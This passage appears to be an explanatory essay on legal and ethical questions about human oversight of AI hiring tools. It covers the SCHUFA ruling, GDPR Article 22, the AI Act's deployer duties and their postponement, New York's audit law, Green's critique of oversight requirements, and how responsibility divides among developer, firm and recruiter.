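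According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the harder question was whether a score is a decision, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The CJEU held that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the Article 22 duties therefore fall on the scoring company as well as the lender.

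Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy (2024), in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, report that European regulators have indicated the ruling may apply outside finance. If the firm's model recommends 700 rejections and the recruiter overturns seven, 99% of those recommendations lead to a rejection, which looks a lot like "almost all cases".

Still, the ruling does not settle the firm's case. The gap that worried the judges arose because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas a firm that runs the model itself can be asked for an explanation directly. The recruiter may also have read all 700 applications and honestly agreed with 693 of the recommendations. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture is not enough to count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision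 and should consider all the relevant data.

If Article 22 does apply, the firm may use the automated decision only when it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. The firm's 1,000 applications seem a weak reason to call automation necessary, since a recruiter could read them all in about a working week.

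Article 22 still applies in its existing form, but the European Commission has proposed that it should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the idea. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped the proposal. The member states have agreed their negotiating position on the wider package, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that talks must wait until the European Parliament has its own.

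### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in employment. It calls an organisation that uses such a system a deployer, and one that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name a provider. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

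- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or override its output, in any particular case, and
- stop it safely.

Lauber-Rönsberg, in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, points out that this idea of oversight is narrow, because it covers intervention while the system is in use but leaves out other kinds of human involvement, such as a review after somebody complains. Meeting the wording on automation bias also may not reduce the bias. The professionals in the European hiring experiment knew that one AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one.

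The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. The firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The law firm Steptoe adds that deployers should tell people about their right to an explanation.

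These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, including Article 22 | Already in force |
| AI literacy: deployers must support their staff's knowledge of AI | Already in force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
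| Articles 14 and 26 for hiring systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A hiring system already in use before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for a public authority. It is unclear whether a new system prompt would count as such a change. A firm could avoid the question by meeting the requirements from the start, since the GDPR already gives it reasons to give the recruiter a real role.

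The same regulation makes it easier to test for bias. Comparing the outcomes of joint decisions by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data, which the GDPR generally prohibits firms from processing. Under the amended AI Act, deployers may now process it where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the safeguards, which include trying synthetic or less sensitive data first, restricting access and deleting the data promptly. It also notes that the change creates no duty to look for bias. Matched pairs with invented names would often satisfy the requirement to try synthetic data first, but they cannot show what happened to the firm's real applicants.

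### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates the same ratios as in the four-fifths rule, by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

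New York City requires an audit of the tool, while the AI Act focuses on what the overseer can do. Each omits something the other covers. The New York audit does not test whether the recruiter can catch a mistake. It also does not have to cover age, so it would not reveal an age bias against the bookkeeper.

The city's rule also applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. A firm can therefore escape this rule, like Article 22, by claiming that a person really decides. This gives employers a reason to exaggerate the recruiter's role, and a regulator needs some way to check the claim.

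### Is the recruiter deciding?

The share of recommendations a recruiter accepts is not enough by itself to determine how responsible the recruiter is for the decisions. Suppose a model is right on 980 of 1,000 applications, and two recruiters each override it 20 times. The first has read the files, and 15 of those overrides correct an error. The second picks 20 applications at random and on average corrects fewer than one error. Both accept 98% of the recommendations, but only the first has much influence on whether applicants get the right decision.

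A better test is whether the recruiter could have decided differently, and would have if there had been a good reason to. Five kinds of evidence are relevant to this test.

| | The recruiter is probably deciding | The model is probably deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can override without permission or penalty | Must defend overrides to a manager, but not approvals |
| Competence | Can assess applicants for this post without the model | Cannot explain a rejection except by repeating the model's reasons |
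| Time | Can put a difficult application aside | Has a quota that allows ten seconds each |
| Information | Sees the full application and knows the model's usual faults | Sees only the recommendation and a summary |
| Record of overrides | Overrides cluster where the model was wrong | There are none, or they are unrelated to its errors |

The AI Act mentions authority and competence, and its reference to "necessary support" could be read to include time. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise the Act for having no provisions on how long oversight should last and too few on how organisations should arrange it. This matters because a firm can give a recruiter training and formal authority, then set a quota that leaves too little time to use them.

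A firm can fill in the first four rows before the recruiter opens any files, but only the record shows whether the recruiter used the authority. If the recruiter approves planted errors at the same rate as correct recommendations, the model is making the decisions, even if the job description assigns them to the recruiter.

Article 22 can also apply to only some of the decisions in one batch of applications. If the recruiter studies the people marked "interview" but approves the rejections in bulk, the firm should assume that Article 22 applies to the rejections.

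### The case for requiring a person

Corrêa and colleagues find three arguments in the literature that connect oversight with fairness. The first is that a person may notice a biased output. The second is that a person, unlike software, has legal personality and can be held liable, which gives victims someone to seek compensation from and gives the overseer a reason to take care. The third is that a person can respond to circumstances. In their example, a teacher learns that a failing student has an undiagnosed health problem or looks after siblings, and offers more time or a different kind of assessment instead of applying the usual standard.

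The right to be heard is related to this last argument but depends less on the reviewer's ability. If the bookkeeper can object, she can point to the certificate on page two, which was overlooked in the first decision. The reviewer then has more information than the model had, so an objection can help even if the reviewer would be worse than the model at judging 1,000 applications from scratch.

Corrêa and colleagues accept that overseers may rely too much on a system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They conclude that oversight still seems preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view.

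### Green's critique

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, disputes that conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. If so, the requirement does harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. A government agency that could not have defended an algorithm's errors can adopt it anyway by promising that a person will check the results. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

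The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The firm could easily create one. If managers allow three hours for 1,000 applications, the recruiter has about 11 seconds for each. The managers have in effect decided how many errors the recruiter can find, but the recruiter's name appears on the rejections.

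Green's claim about human ability is a little too general. People copied biased advice in some hiring experiments, but recruiters at Jobindex produced more balanced lists than the AI did. His point about legitimacy holds even if people don't fail every time, because a firm can benefit from saying "a person reviews every decision" without finding out whether the review has any effect.

In the report by Langer and colleagues, Langer and Sterz argue that an overseer who lacks the control or the facts needed for effective oversight is not morally responsible either. If they are right, a firm cannot make such a person responsible just by giving them the title. A recruiter with 11 seconds and a summary lacks both, so most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work that way. The accountability argument for oversight then fails when the oversight is a formality.

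### Proving that oversight works

One reply to Green is that bad oversight should be improved with more training and clearer screens. This is reasonable where such changes have been shown to help, but many of the results are mixed, and a bad system can stay in use for years on the promise that its review will improve later.

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests for the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. An experiment would be needed to show that people press an override button at the right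 times, since a checklist could only confirm that the button exists.

One serious difficulty is that a small firm could not run such an experiment by itself. If it relied on its supplier's results, it would still have to check that its own recruiters have time and training similar to those of the recruiters tested. A second serious difficulty is that nobody demanded such proof from the recruiter who worked alone, who may have been slow, inconsistent or prejudiced. A rule that tests only the new arrangement could therefore keep a worse one in place.

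The firm should therefore show, before it sends any letters, that the recruiter with the model does at least as well as the recruiter alone, both in accuracy and in the treatment of different groups. If it justifies using the model by saying that the recruiter can catch errors, it should also show that the recruiter can. Green's public review was designed for governments and has no exact equivalent in a private firm, but the firm could publish the results or give them to its employees' representatives.

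### Dividing responsibility

Each party should be responsible for what it controls and knows. The developer controls how the model was trained and knows when it changes. The operator chooses the task, the system prompt, the review screen and the reviewer's workload. The reviewer controls only individual decisions, under the conditions the operator has set. Any of the three could be at fault for the bookkeeper's rejection, depending on what the records show.

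| What the records show | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| The debiasing prompt never mentioned age, and nobody tested for it | The firm |
| The prompt passed its tests, then the developer changed the model without notice | The developer, and the firm if it skipped its regular retests |
| The software failed to display page two | The supplier, and the firm if it had ignored earlier reports |
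| The recruiter had 11 seconds | The firm |
| The recruiter had enough time and saw the certificate, but disliked her age | The recruiter, and the firm as employer |

The firm is the natural party to hold responsible for the wording of a debiasing prompt, because it chooses the aim and can test the result on its own applications. The developer should disclose what it knows about how the model responds to such prompts, and should not advertise one as a cure for discrimination based only on short invented cases. A supplier that writes the prompt and hides it from its customers takes on the responsibility they would otherwise have, because recruiters cannot be held responsible for wording they could neither see nor change.

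A firm that deploys an AI system may have more legal duties than it expects. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a deployer can also count as a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act, for example if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk when it wasn't before. A firm could do this by using a system prompt to turn an ordinary chatbot into a screening tool. It would then have the provider's duties too, including designing the oversight in Article 14.

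The bookkeeper should not have to work out whether the model, the prompt or the recruiter failed before she complains. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides how and why to use her data must be able to show that it complied with the law, so she can take her complaint to the firm. The firm can recover costs from the supplier if their contract allows it. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice of model changes, because otherwise the firm may be responsible for a system that differs from the one it tested.
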